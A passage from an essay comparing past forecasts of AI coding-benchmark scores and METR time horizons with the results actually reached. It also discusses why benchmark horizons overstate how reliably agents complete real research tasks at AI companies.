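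Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% with the simple harness mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic reported about 81% for the model. The forecast was much too low for simple agents and somewhat too high for the best ones, though the first comparison is approximate because a simple harness is not quite the same as little preparation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored recent gains from longer thinking time and might be too conservative.

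*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in a thread started by tdo noted that the best score that month was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and people with a record of accurate predictions instead underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. The panel forecast a score of 14%, and the best model reached 33%.

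| Forecast | Predicted | Reached | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple agents on SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 77% | 1.0 too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents on SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 81% | 0.5 too high |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% | 75% | 0.6 too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% | 33% | 1.1 too low |

The two forecasts that were too high both predicted the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty grading may have held scores down. OpenAI's audit found about 82 problems whose tests reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all of those tests would score about 84%, below both forecasts. That is not a strict limit, because some models can still pass such tests by matching the original fix, but neither forecast seems to have accounted for the faulty tests.

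Forecasts made just before reasoning models spread tended to be too low. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in ability up to the start of September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case, and found that it slightly underestimated ability over the following year. Forecasts of how much AI use would speed up AI research may also have been too low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI use to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic.

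A forecast can also look worse halfway through than it does later. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, another commenter in the thread took this as strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted four hours at the end of that year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. Judged by that single point, the curve was a few months too early.

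All four forecasts in the table are about programming, and three are about agents. There are no comparable records for instruction following or closed-book facts, so we can't tell whether forecasters do better or worse on them. Sarma and colleagues see the shortage of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field, because it prevents anyone from measuring how accurate a forecasting method usually is.

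### Accurate scores and misleading conclusions about work

A forecast can predict a score correctly and still give the wrong idea of what models can do at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored by a program, involve no other agents, seldom limit resources, and rarely penalize a mistake. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Extending a trend in automatically scored tasks is little help in predicting when models would design useful ones.

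Researchers can now use records from AI companies to compare forecast horizons with real work. Naam estimated that agents complete research tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from whose speed is used to measure task length. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may need only a tenth of the time. If company researchers judge length by their own speed, this alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the remaining gap is uncertain.

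Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's other figures look more favorable. Its *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can help reconcile the two accounts. If we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and draw a curve through each month's pair of results, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes, doubling every five months, which is close to the usual trend. But the curve also becomes flatter, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, near Naam's estimate. This rough calculation uses four numbers, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, but it suggests that agents got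 much better at sometimes finishing long tasks while hardly improving at reliably finishing short ones.

A forecast of the 50% horizon could therefore be right and still mislead a manager who needs reliable work. The type of task matters as well as its length. Agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of tasks to monitor a training run, 35% of tasks to launch one, and 25% of tasks to write code for the systems that run finished models.
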